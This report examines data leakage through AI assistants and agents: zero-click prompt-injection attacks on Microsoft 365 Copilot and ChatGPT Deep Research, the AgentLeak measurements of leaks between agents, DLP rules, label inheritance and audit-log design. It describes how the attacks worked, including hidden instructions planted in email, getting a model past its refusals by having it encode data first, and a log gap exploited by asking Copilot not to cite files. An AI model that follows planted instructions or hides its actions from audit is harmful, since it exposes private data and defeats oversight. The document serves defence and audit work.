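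Researchers keep finding new ways to get data out of the same product. In August 2026, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could give an attacker a live, two-way channel into a user's Copilot session. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click attacks. Simonovich's group, Cato AI Labs, was formerly called Aim Labs.

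The three ReLeak attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) adds that traffic got out of Copilot's sandbox, an isolated area for running code, despite a documented block. One of the routes again went through Bing, as Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no criminal use.

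These reports come from companies that sell security products, and they describe demonstrations, not thefts from customers. But they show that Microsoft's 2025 fixes for particular routes did not remove the general weakness. A hospital would be unwise to treat traffic as safe merely because it goes to a Microsoft address.

### When the data leaves from the provider's servers

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the victim's browser made the first request, so the customer's equipment at least carried some trace of the leak. An agent that browses the web from its provider's data centre can make that request without the victim's browser.

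Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report, and that users can connect to services such as Gmail. The researchers sent a test mailbox an email containing instructions hidden from human readers, for example as white text on a white background. The mailbox also held a message from a human resources department with an employee's name and address. When the user asked for research on the day's email, the agent read both messages and opened a URL that contained the employee's details.

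OpenAI's servers made that request. Radware says that a company's web gateway, endpoint monitoring and browser policies could not see or intercept it, because it never touched the user's device or the company's network. The company's equipment would have carried the user's question to ChatGPT and the finished report back, but neither had to contain anything suspicious. A content policy did not limit the destination either, because such policies apply to pages in a browser. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could open.

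OpenAI's safeguards stopped the first attempts. The agent refused direct requests to send personal data to an outside address, and sometimes it opened the address without adding the data. The researchers succeeded when they got the model to encode the data first, supposedly to protect it. The software that carried out the request then received an apparently meaningless string instead of a name and address. With this change, the attack worked every time in repeated tests, although Radware does not say how many it ran. So even a check in the right place, on the provider's own servers, failed because it came after the model had encoded the data.

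Radware reported the flaw in June 2025 and found it fixed in early August. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports that OpenAI fixed it. Radware called it the first purely server-side leak of sensitive data. Its researchers expect the same method to work with other connected services, such as file storage, calendars and chat, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

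A customer might still find part of the event in the mailbox provider's records, if those show which messages the agent opened. But the user had asked the agent to read the mail, so the records would show only authorised access. Only the agent's provider could connect that access with the outgoing request.

### What passes between agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents, and conventional tools also do not inspect the messages between them. In a hospital, one agent might take an appointment request and ask a second to check the patient's insurance. The first agent may send the second the entire medical record, while the patient sees only the final confirmation.

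In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and general corporate work. Each scenario has a task and typically 29 private details, about three of which the task requires. Experts in each field judged which details were necessary. Any other detail counts as a leak if it appears in one of seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, inputs to tools, results from tools, shared memory, logs, and saved files.

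The researchers ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable traces (records of complete runs). They measured three of the seven channels at this scale. The table gives the results for the two-agent version.

| Channel | Traces with at least one leak |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
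| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

A single agent leaked private details in its final output more often, in 43.2% of traces. Splitting the task between two agents therefore made the visible output look safer while private details spread further inside the system. The researchers caution that the two-agent version also had more structured prompts, which may explain some of the improvement in final outputs.

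In *AgentLeak*, 41.7% of all traces had a clean final output but a leak in another channel. Only 68.9% of traces contained any leak, so an audit of outputs alone would miss about 60% of the traces that leaked. The paper understates the problem by describing 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss. In healthcare, 62.4% of all traces had a clean output and a leak elsewhere.

The researchers checked two other channels, tool calls and logs, on a sample of 100 scenarios per model. Depending on the model, agents sent unnecessary private data to tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. These leaks may matter more to a hospital than leaks in messages between agents, because a tool can belong to another company. Leaks into logs were even worse. Logs contained private details even in some cases where the agent had decided not to send them to a tool, because the agent's written reasoning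 was also logged.

Most of this leakage happened without an attacker. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of traces with no attack, 70.6% with a weak attack and 66.3% with a strong one. *AgentLeak* also reports lower rates of 28% to 35% in a smaller test of four software frameworks without attacks. It attributes the difference to the attacks in the main test, but the main test's leak rate was about as high without them. The two tests probably differed in some other way, and the lower range shows that the headline rate depends heavily on the set-up.

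Filtering the final output did not reduce leaks in the other channels. In a separate test without attackers, one such filter cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1%, but the rate in messages and memory stayed at 31% because the filter did not receive that text. When the researchers put a similar filter on the internal channels in 120 scenarios, leaks there fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents no longer received details they needed.

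### How AgentLeak recognises a leak

The *AgentLeak* detector has three tiers. The first searches for unique markers the researchers planted among the private details. The second looks for known formats, such as social security numbers, card numbers and diagnosis codes. The third is a language model that judges whether a passage discloses a private detail in different words, for example by saying a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code. The researchers compared the tiers on 1,000 passages.

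| Detector | Leaks found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Markers only | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers and formats | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Language model only | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three tiers | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The first two rows agree with the evidence on reworded data. A hospital that gained access to its agents' messages but checked them only with pattern rules would still miss about four leaks in five. The false positive rates are less certain, because adding detectors should not reduce false alarms and the paper elsewhere gives 4.8% as the rate for the language model alone. An expert reviewed 100 of the leaks the system reported and agreed with 94, so the main results are unlikely to be mostly false alarms.

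*AgentLeak* also reports that 82% of the leaks it detected were rewordings that only the language model found. The counts behind that percentage total just 226 leaks, although more than 3,400 traces contained at least one. The 82% therefore suggests that rewording is common, but it is not a precise estimate.

The detector also had a list of the details that each scenario's task required, so the researchers could classify anything else as a leak. A hospital would have to write such a list for each kind of task its agents perform, or use a model to estimate which details are needed.

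All five models are old by the standards of late 2026: Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini. Messages between agents contained at least one leak in 28.1% of traces with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. Because models of roughly the same generation varied this much, the averages are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The study also tested only pairs of agents, and only in English. But a filter on final outputs cannot read messages between agents, whichever model writes them.

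El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between an agent sharing more than a task requires, the greater risk that follows, and a breach in which an unauthorised person obtains the data. Their main figures measure the first, so a leak they count has not necessarily reached an outsider. If both agents belong to the hospital and nobody else can read their messages, the complaint has not left the hospital, though the researchers argue that unnecessary sharing may itself conflict with privacy law. The copies create the danger, because one agent might save the complaint in shared memory and another might use it days later to answer the supplier. The mail gateway would inspect only that answer.

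## Do data loss prevention rules work when applied to the AI assistant itself?

Vendors have responded to these gaps with DLP rules designed for AI tools. These rules check what people type into chatbots and what an organisation's software sends to AI providers, and they limit which files an assistant may read. Limiting file access is the best defence against paraphrase, because the assistant can't summarise the complaint file for the supplier if a rule keeps that file out of its context.

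| Placement | What a rule can do there | What it cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Block the prompt, or only the web search | Attached files; files the assistant finds for itself |
| Browser or endpoint | Detect or block pasting and uploading | Personal devices; anything on the provider's servers |
| Model gateway | Block, redact or replace sensitive values | Traffic that takes another route |
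| Assistant's search | Keep files and emails with chosen labels out of answers | Sensitive files that nobody has labelled |

### Prompts and browsers

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an administrator chooses which types of sensitive data to look for in prompts, such as passport or payment card numbers. When a prompt contains a match, Copilot can either refuse to answer and run no searches with the prompt, or answer from the organisation's own files without searching the web. A web search would send a query based on the prompt to an outside service. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data*, warns that administrators may enforce the wrong option. If they block only web searches, Copilot still processes the card numbers.

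Both rules check only the text a user types into a prompt, not the files attached to it. This was still the case at the start of December 2026, according to *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), on the blog Information security and compliance. Microsoft has announced a preview of attachment scanning, and most of the features announced at the same event are due in preview in January 2027. Until attachment scanning is available, the hospital could stop a clerk from typing a patient's social security number into Copilot but not from attaching the patient's whole record. Neither rule would have prevented the leak to the supplier, because the assistant took the sensitive text from a file.

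An organisation can also have a rule that doesn't block anything. For example, Microsoft's default policy for Copilot prompts starts in simulation mode, which only logs matches.

Microsoft can build checks into Copilot because it runs the service. For ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other outside chatbots, it checks on the device or in its Edge browser when the user pastes text or uploads a file. buckleyPLANET's *Purview DLP Isn’t Just Watching Copilot Anymore* (2026) cautions that support for an outside chatbot does not mean that the features are the same as for Copilot. Administrators have to find out which checks apply to each service, and where.

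Data loss prevention rules applied to an AI assistant work for cases such as a clerk pasting patient notes into a chatbot, but they do not cover what an agent later does on its provider's servers, as in the ShadowLeak attack.

Agents that run on an employee's own computer are a newer problem. The December post on Information security and compliance advises security chiefs to treat them as a new exfiltration channel and to decide which data must never leave in a prompt or tool call. The same blog's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tools can now discover 60 types of local agent, up from three. A hospital that discovers an agent still needs a rule to limit what the agent sends.

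### A gateway in front of every model

A model gateway is a server that relays an organisation's requests to AI models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, published in October 2026, describes the gateway PayPal built on Envoy, an open-source program for relaying network traffic. As of September 2026, more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications used PayPal's gateway to reach over 100 models from several providers.

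For applications that handle sensitive data, the gateway holds each request while pattern rules and a purpose-trained detection model check the text. Both run inside PayPal's own network, so the check is complete before any text reaches an outside provider. Depending on the application's policy, the gateway then blocks the request, masks or removes the sensitive values, or replaces each value with a realistic surrogate in the same format. If it uses surrogates, it keeps the originals and puts them back into the model's response.

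The paper favors surrogates over redaction for conversations because redaction can keep the model from completing a task. For example, a model cannot apply an age limit if the date of birth is masked. A surrogate date fills the gap, but the model could still apply the limit wrongly if the false date implies a different age.

PayPal sets a separate policy for each application because applications differ in how sensitive their data is and how many false alarms they can tolerate. If a check cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request, so an outage in the detection system interrupts work but does not let unchecked data through.

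A gateway of this kind can check the model's context, which conventional tools usually cannot. When an agent retrieves a document, its software sends the document to the model as part of the next request. If that request passes through the gateway, the gateway can inspect the document, even though mail gateways and browsers never receive it.

But PayPal designed the check to keep data from AI providers, and the hospital's data went to a supplier. If the assistant's summary had included the patient's name, the model would have used a surrogate name, and the gateway would have restored the real one before the assistant sent the email. The supplier would then have received the patient's name, even though the AI provider never did. To prevent that, the hospital would need another check between the model's response and the mail program. The paper lists tool calls and autonomous agents among the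 things PayPal is still working to bring under the same gateway.

The paper lists other limits. The detection model's accuracy varies with the type of data, so PayPal still relies on classifying its applications and on contracts with providers. The gateway handles credentials for every provider, which makes it an attractive target. Its policies need continual adjustment. The paper also draws on the experience of only one large company.

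The paper is good evidence that a large company can put DLP in front of many models at once, but it gives no detection rate or false positive rate for these checks, so it provides very little evidence of how many leaks they prevent. It reports that the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request, but that test covered tasks such as authentication and routing, so it doesn't show how much a detection model would slow requests.

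### Keeping labelled files out of answers

Label-based exclusion works at an earlier point. For example, an administrator writes a rule that Copilot must not process items labelled "Confidential". When someone asks a question, Copilot still searches with that person's permissions, but if it finds a Confidential file, it does not use the file's content in its answer. The person can still open the file directly, because the rule restricts only Copilot.

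Excluding documents by label does not depend on recognising any wording, so it suits semantic leaks better than a content rule does. If the hospital had labelled the complaint and excluded that label, the assistant could not have summarised it, whatever instructions the supplier's message contained. But the hospital's own complaints team could not have used the assistant on complaints either.

Excluded items can still appear among an answer's citations. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) lists citations and titles among the things that still leak. A file called "Complaint about infusion pump, ward 6" would disclose a good deal through its title alone. Copilot also tells the user that it left out some relevant content because of the organisation's policy. Organisations can now link that message to their own guidance (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot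 Adds Custom Access Messages*). The message helps staff understand why an answer is incomplete, but it also confirms that relevant material exists.

The rule also has gaps in coverage. According to Microsoft, it applies to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, the company's cloud document stores, and to files open in an Office program. It covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, so an older email could carry the right label and still reach the model. It doesn't cover calendar invitations.

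In documentation from April 2026, Microsoft says that DLP cannot stop its own Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, from summarising labelled files. The agent checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel. It could therefore show a summary to colleagues who aren't allowed to open the original file, though it warns the person asking of this risk.

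The largest gap is files without labels. Microsoft plans to let administrators exclude unlabelled files and emails from Cowork, its assistant for longer tasks, if it has already classified them as sensitive, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026). The feature is due in January 2027. It should help with files full of card numbers, but probably less with a complaint written in ordinary English, because detectors are much worse at recognising that kind of text.

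Encryption is a stricter alternative. A label can encrypt a file and withhold the right to extract text from it. Bertram notes that this prevents summaries even in places that a DLP rule does not cover. Users also can't copy text from the file, wherever it goes, so Bertram suggests encryption for the few files that no machine should read.

The hospital could also have kept the planted instruction out of its assistant's context with a setting that excluded the supplier's message. In August 2026, Microsoft released a preview setting that stops Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The setting is off by default, and a purchasing department that wants help with supplier mail would have good reason to leave it off.

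### Does a summary inherit its source's label?

Suppose the hospital lets its assistant read files labeled Confidential but has a mail rule that blocks messages with that label from leaving the hospital. The rule would block the assistant's summary of such a file only if the summary also carried the label.

Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* says that Copilot gives generated content the most restrictive label among its sources. A document based on a Confidential complaint and a General delivery schedule would become Confidential. The mail rule could then block it even if the document shared no wording with the complaint.

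Whether Copilot's output receives a sensitivity label depends on where the output goes. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* states that labels do not apply directly to prompts or responses. In Outlook, the user chooses a label for a message containing Copilot's text, unless the organisation has set a default or automatic one. Generated files are better protected because, since July 2026, they take the highest label among their sources, and Copilot notifies the user if it cannot apply a label, according to Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026).

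The assistant emailed the hospital's summary without a person reviewing it first. If the hospital relied on staff to choose labels in Outlook, the email could have gone out unlabeled.

Some sources have no label to pass on. Microsoft explains that a file does not inherit the label of the site or team that contains it, so a complaint stored on a Confidential site may be unlabelled. Copilot also does not recognise labels that protect Teams chats and meetings, or labels on data from outside systems an organisation has connected to it.

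Microsoft's rules are stricter when Copilot adds text to an existing document. An inherited label replaces a lower one, even one that a person chose, but not a higher one. If Copilot cannot apply the inherited label, for example because the destination is read-only, it does not add the text.

Even if labels were always inherited correctly, some would be too strict, because an inherited label is based on a text's sources rather than on what the text discloses. A report containing only the sentence "the hospital received twelve complaints in March" would become Confidential if its sources were. Staff who meet too many such labels may start removing them. Inheriting too little creates the opposite problem, and Microsoft's guidance warns that careless users and attackers could both use an agent to restate sensitive content in a form that loses its label and passes DLP.

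### The Copilot Chat fault of January 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that organisations had labelled Confidential and excluded by a DLP policy. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft described it in service advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) attributes the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February.

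In Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said that the user had written the messages Copilot summarized, and added, "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see." On that account, a doctor might have received a summary of their own confidential email, but not of a colleague's mailbox. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* infers that Copilot could probably read whole threads in those folders, including other people's messages. The user would normally have been entitled to read those too.

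The fault did not in itself cause a leak under the definition of DLP used here, because the recipient was entitled to the information. Microsoft did not say how many organisations the fault affected, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*. Microsoft also claimed that its data protection policies "remained intact". This is true only in that the policies still existed, since Copilot did not follow them for mail in those two folders.

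This was an ordinary software fault that gave the model messages it should not have received. No attacker planted an instruction, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the model read the label and ignored it. Programmers could correct the fault with a code change, but nobody has a comparable fix for prompt injection.

After the code was fixed, the rule kept a confidential message's content out of Copilot's answer in one customer's test. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a message marked Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, which still revealed that a message existed.

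Customers had done their part by labelling the messages and writing the policy, but they depended on one piece of Microsoft's code to apply it. Encryption, the obvious second control, would probably not have helped. Microsoft says that whoever encrypts an item always keeps the right to extract its text, so Copilot can always return it to that person. The faulty folders held that kind of mail. Refusing requests when a check fails, as PayPal's gateway does, might not have helped either. It protects against a check that starts and cannot finish, but here the software seems to have treated the messages as allowed.

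The fault had limited consequences because Copilot Chat showed the summaries to the people who had written the emails. The same fault could be much worse in the hospital's assistant, which reads messages from outsiders and can send mail. If exclusion failed there, the assistant could send a labelled complaint to the supplier, and only a later check on outgoing mail could stop it.

A customer can test for this kind of fault without access to Microsoft's code. Bertram's guide recommends comparing Copilot's answers to the same question before and after a policy takes effect. The hospital could extend this by keeping a labelled dummy message in every mail folder and asking Copilot about each one regularly, not just when it first sets up the policy. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros notes that Sent Items seems an easy place to test.

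### How often do approved tools expose data?

In November 2026, BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, published a survey it had paid for. The 400 respondents, half in the UK and half in the US, make decisions about IT security at firms that employ over 500 people. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 47% had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools. Of the organisations with an incident, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved.

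Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, describes the 77% as a share of incidents, but BlackFog's chief executive describes it as a share of organisations. These shares could differ because an organisation may have had several incidents, only one of which involved an approved tool. If the 77% is a share of the 47% of respondents who reported exposure, about 36% of all respondents reported exposure through an approved tool.

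This shows that approving a tool does not make it safe, but not that approved tools are riskier than others. Staff probably use approved tools more, so we would expect many incidents to involve them. The published figures do not show how many of the affected organisations had DLP on those tools, what it missed, or whether the data reached anyone outside.

Many respondents may not have known what their tools had exposed. Fewer than half (48%) could produce records showing what kinds of data had gone out this way, and 56% said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. Some incidents will have gone unnoticed, and some reported ones may rest on little more than a manager's impression. A further 35% had a written policy on what staff must not enter into prompts but did not enforce it technically, so an exposure at one of those companies would not show whether DLP works.

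BlackFog has a commercial interest in these results, and much of the other published writing on the failure of DLP also comes from companies that sell a replacement or an addition. Varonis, Radware and Cato reported real flaws, which the affected vendors fixed, but security companies have less reason to publicise cases where an existing product worked. Microsoft sells DLP and so has the opposite interest, which makes the gaps it lists in its own manuals some of the more believable evidence.

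Successes are also harder to find because a blocked upload usually leaves no breach to announce. A hospital could learn more from its own records than from these surveys. It could run a prompt rule in simulation mode and review a sample of the matches by hand to estimate how many real disclosures the rule would have stopped and how much legitimate work it would have interrupted. To estimate what the rule misses, the hospital would also have to review some prompts that did not match.

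## What must an agent's audit log record?

Suppose the supplier rings the hospital the next morning to ask why it has received an email about a patient's complaint. The hospital then has to work out what the assistant did and why, and ordinary logs may not help much. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that follows a planted instruction and sends a developer's credentials to an outsider, while its logs contain only legitimate-looking tool calls. Such a log can be accurate in every entry and still omit what led the agent to make the calls.

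*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case much like the hospital's, in which an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper argues that an auditor must establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

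### From an investigator's questions to a list of fields

A leak makes those questions more specific, and the table gives the fields that would answer each one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists most of these fields. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a logging system, and their paper on it, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), adds others.

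| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Person, session, time, text of the request |
| What was the agent told? | Version of the system prompt; every other text in the context, with its source |
| What did it read? | Each file, message and tool result, with its version, sensitivity label and hash |
| What did it do? | Each tool call the model proposed, with all its inputs; what the software ran; the result; any attempt that a rule blocked |
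| Under whose authority? | Account and permissions used; the agent's own identity and version; who delegated the task; rules applied; any human approval |
| What left? | Recipient or web address; the text or file sent; confirmation from the receiving program |

Logs often record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but not the query or the data returned. Similarly, an entry that reads only "mail sent" would be of little use to the hospital.

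The log should include blocked attempts because they affect how later actions are interpreted. If a rule stopped the assistant's first email and the assistant then reworded it and got it through, the hospital has a different problem than if the first email had gone through. A log of only successful calls would make the two cases look the same.

The authority fields are often missing in practice. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person in all their systems. An agent's call that has a valid credential but no traceable person behind it is easy to overlook because it passes every check. Even a complete chain of digital signatures can prove that the holder of a key delegated a task, but not that this person intended the particular email that resulted.

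Leaving out one field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. Suppose the hospital forbids the assistant to email an outside address after opening a patient's file unless a person approves. If the log has no field for approval, nobody can tell from the log whether the assistant broke the rule, however many events it contains. Nian and colleagues therefore allow an audit three outcomes: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell.

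Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy problems, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Reasoning can also misstate why the model acted, and in the *AgentLeak* study it was one way private details got into logs. Without it, an investigator loses a possible clue, but the proposed call and the text in the context are better evidence.

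### A complete record of the hospital's email

Suppose a purchasing clerk had asked the assistant to answer the morning's supplier mail. An adequate record of the step that sent the summary might look like this (all values are invented).

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event and time | Session 412, event 7; 3 March, 09:14:32 |
| Person and request | Purchasing clerk, account 118; "Answer this morning's supplier mail" |
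| Agent | Mail assistant 3.2; model name and version; system prompt version 14 |
| Text in context | System prompt (hospital, trusted); clerk's request (staff, trusted); supplier's message 2207 (outside, untrusted); complaint file 931, version 2 (hospital, no sensitivity label) |
| Proposed call | Send mail to the supplier's address, with subject and body |
| Body | Pointer to the stored text, and its hash |
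| Authority | Clerk's permission to send mail, which the assistant has used since 09:10 |
| Rule applied | Outgoing mail rule, version 8: no match, allowed |
| Human approval | None requested |
| What ran | The proposed call, unchanged |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message; message ID |
| Integrity | Hash of event 6; hash of this event |

From this one record, an investigator could see that the assistant had an outside supplier's message and a complaint file in its context when it emailed that supplier. The record also shows that the content rule ran and found nothing, so the hospital need not check whether somebody had switched it off. It does not prove that the supplier's message caused the email. For that, the investigator would need the earlier events in the session, including what the assistant searched for and which passages the search returned.

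### What Microsoft's Copilot log contains

Microsoft 365 Copilot produces a real record for comparison. If a customer has auditing switched on, the service writes a CopilotInteraction record whenever someone uses it. The table matches the common fields in Microsoft's documentation to the same six questions.

| Question | Fields in the record | What an investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | User, time, application | Text of the request |
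| What was the agent told? | Message IDs; a flag for a jailbreak attempt in the prompt; a flag for prompt injection in a source | Text of the messages and of the injected instruction |
| What did it read? | ID, name, location and sensitivity label of each resource | The passages that reached the model |
| What did it do? | Read, create or modify, with success or failure; plugins | Full inputs and results of tool calls |
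| Under whose authority? | User; agent ID, name and version; details of a policy that blocked or restricted access | Any human approval; who delegated the task to the agent |
| What left? | No common field | Recipient and content |

Microsoft says these are some of the common properties, so records for particular products may hold more. The list of accessed resources is the most useful part. In the hospital case, it should include both the supplier's message and the complaint file. A mail log and a file log would list them separately, if at all.

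The injection flag is called XPIADetected, after Microsoft's term "cross prompt injection attack". It applies to an individual resource, so a positive value on the supplier's message would lead an investigator to the planted text. A negative value means only that the detector found nothing. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's injection classifier, so a record of that attack could well have carried a negative flag.

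The Copilot audit record holds an ID for each prompt and response, a flag that distinguishes them, and a size field that Microsoft does not currently use, but it does not hold their text. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes finding the text in compliance records inside the user's mailbox, partly in an encoded form that is easy to decode. An investigator therefore has to match at least two sets of records, and a third if the assistant sent mail, because the recipient would be in the mail server's log.

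Keeping the text separate lets staff who monitor the audit log see which files Copilot used without being able to read everyone's conversations.

### The Copilot audit gap of 2025

For at least part of 2025, the list of accessed resources in Copilot's audit log could be incomplete. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman describes finding the problem on 4 July while testing a product that depended on the log. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log listed the file. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still summarised it, but the log did not list it.

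An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read files without leaving the usual trace. Korman says it could also happen by accident, which is how he noticed it. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

Korman reported it at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the fault as one its staff were trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August. Office 365 IT Pros then tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and this time the audit record included the file.

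Microsoft did not plan to tell customers about the flaw. It first told Korman that it issues a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, only when customers must act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. When Korman objected that its published policy said otherwise, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that the policy allows Microsoft to refuse a CVE number for that reason, but thinks the policy is wrong. He points to organisations subject to HIPAA, which may rely on these logs to show who opened patients' records.

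This is Korman's account of private exchanges, and his company had a product to build on the log. But his main argument is sound. Updating Copilot could not restore entries it had never written. A customer with an open investigation had nothing to install, but needed to stop treating a file's absence from the log as evidence that Copilot had not opened it.

Microsoft has not published the cause. The simplest explanation is that the software built its list of accessed files from the links in Copilot's answer. Such a list would include only the files the answer cited, and the model may read ten files and cite two. Anyone who can influence the answer can also influence its citations. The email used in EchoLeak told Copilot not to cite it, and the EchoLeak flaw was open during some of the same months. Nobody seems to have tested the two together, but the instruction that hid the email from the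 user might also have kept it out of the log.

In the safer design, the program that opens a file writes the log entry as it opens the file, before the model produces any text. Asking the model to include or omit links in its answer then has no effect on the log.

### Recording data each time it moves

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) applies this design to everything an agent reads and writes. It focuses on the harness, which is all the code that runs between calls to the model. The harness assembles the context, runs the tools and stores the agent's memory, so it can record the data it moves without relying on the model to report it. The paper identifies eight kinds of transfer, each of which should produce a record.

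| Transfer | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool's result enters the context | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, hash, the call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Rules, tool descriptions and memories enter the context | Hash of each; which memories the harness admitted |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older text | The user's constraints and the identifiers that it kept or dropped |
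| Memory write | Text goes into storage that outlasts the session | Source passages, their labels, the writer |
| Consolidation | The harness merges stored memories | Source entries; entries it replaced or revoked |
| Action | A tool call has an effect outside the agent | Tool, inputs and their origins, approval, number of times run |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | What it restored; effects that it could not undo |
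| Delegation | One agent passes a task to another | Task, data and permissions passed; result returned |

A log of tool calls covers only the action and some of the observations. The others matter too, as compaction shows. When a session gets too long for the model, the harness compacts it by replacing older text with a summary. In one benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. If the hospital's clerk had begun by telling the assistant never to send patient information outside, the harness might have dropped that instruction an hour later. Without a record of the compaction, the assistant would appear to have ignored an instruction that was no longer in its context.

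The log should record memory writes, because information saved in one session can leak in a later one. An assistant might save a note about a complaint on Monday and use it in an email to a supplier on Thursday. Thursday's tool calls would not show the complaint file being opened. If the log links the note to its source passages, an investigator can trace the email back to Monday's session.

The harness also has to supply the source labels, because an attacker can write a false label into a message. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Attaching each result to the tool call that produced it closed that loophole.

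The researchers compared four kinds of record on 240 multi-step runs, half normal and half with a planted fault. The faults included injected instructions with a false source, constraints lost in compaction, and an old approval that the agent reused after a rollback.

| Record | Faults detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans in OpenTelemetry's format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
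| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The design of the test partly explains these differences. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults at the transfers that their own records cover, and a log with no field for compaction was bound to do badly on compaction faults. They have not yet tested the system on live production work. In their most informative test, they removed their own record's links from each passage to its source, and the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. If the hospital could add only one thing to a log of tool calls, those links would be a good choice.

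### Checking a tool call before it runs

A harness can also make a tool call wait for a decision. Aegis, a tool built by Nian and colleagues, does this by sitting between the model's request and the program that would carry it out. It extracts the text from the call's inputs, scans it for signs of risk, applies the organisation's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Because every call has to pass through Aegis, it can also write a signed record of each decision.

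In the researchers' tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Aegis would block new ones. The delay figures are more reliable because they depend much less on which attacks were chosen.

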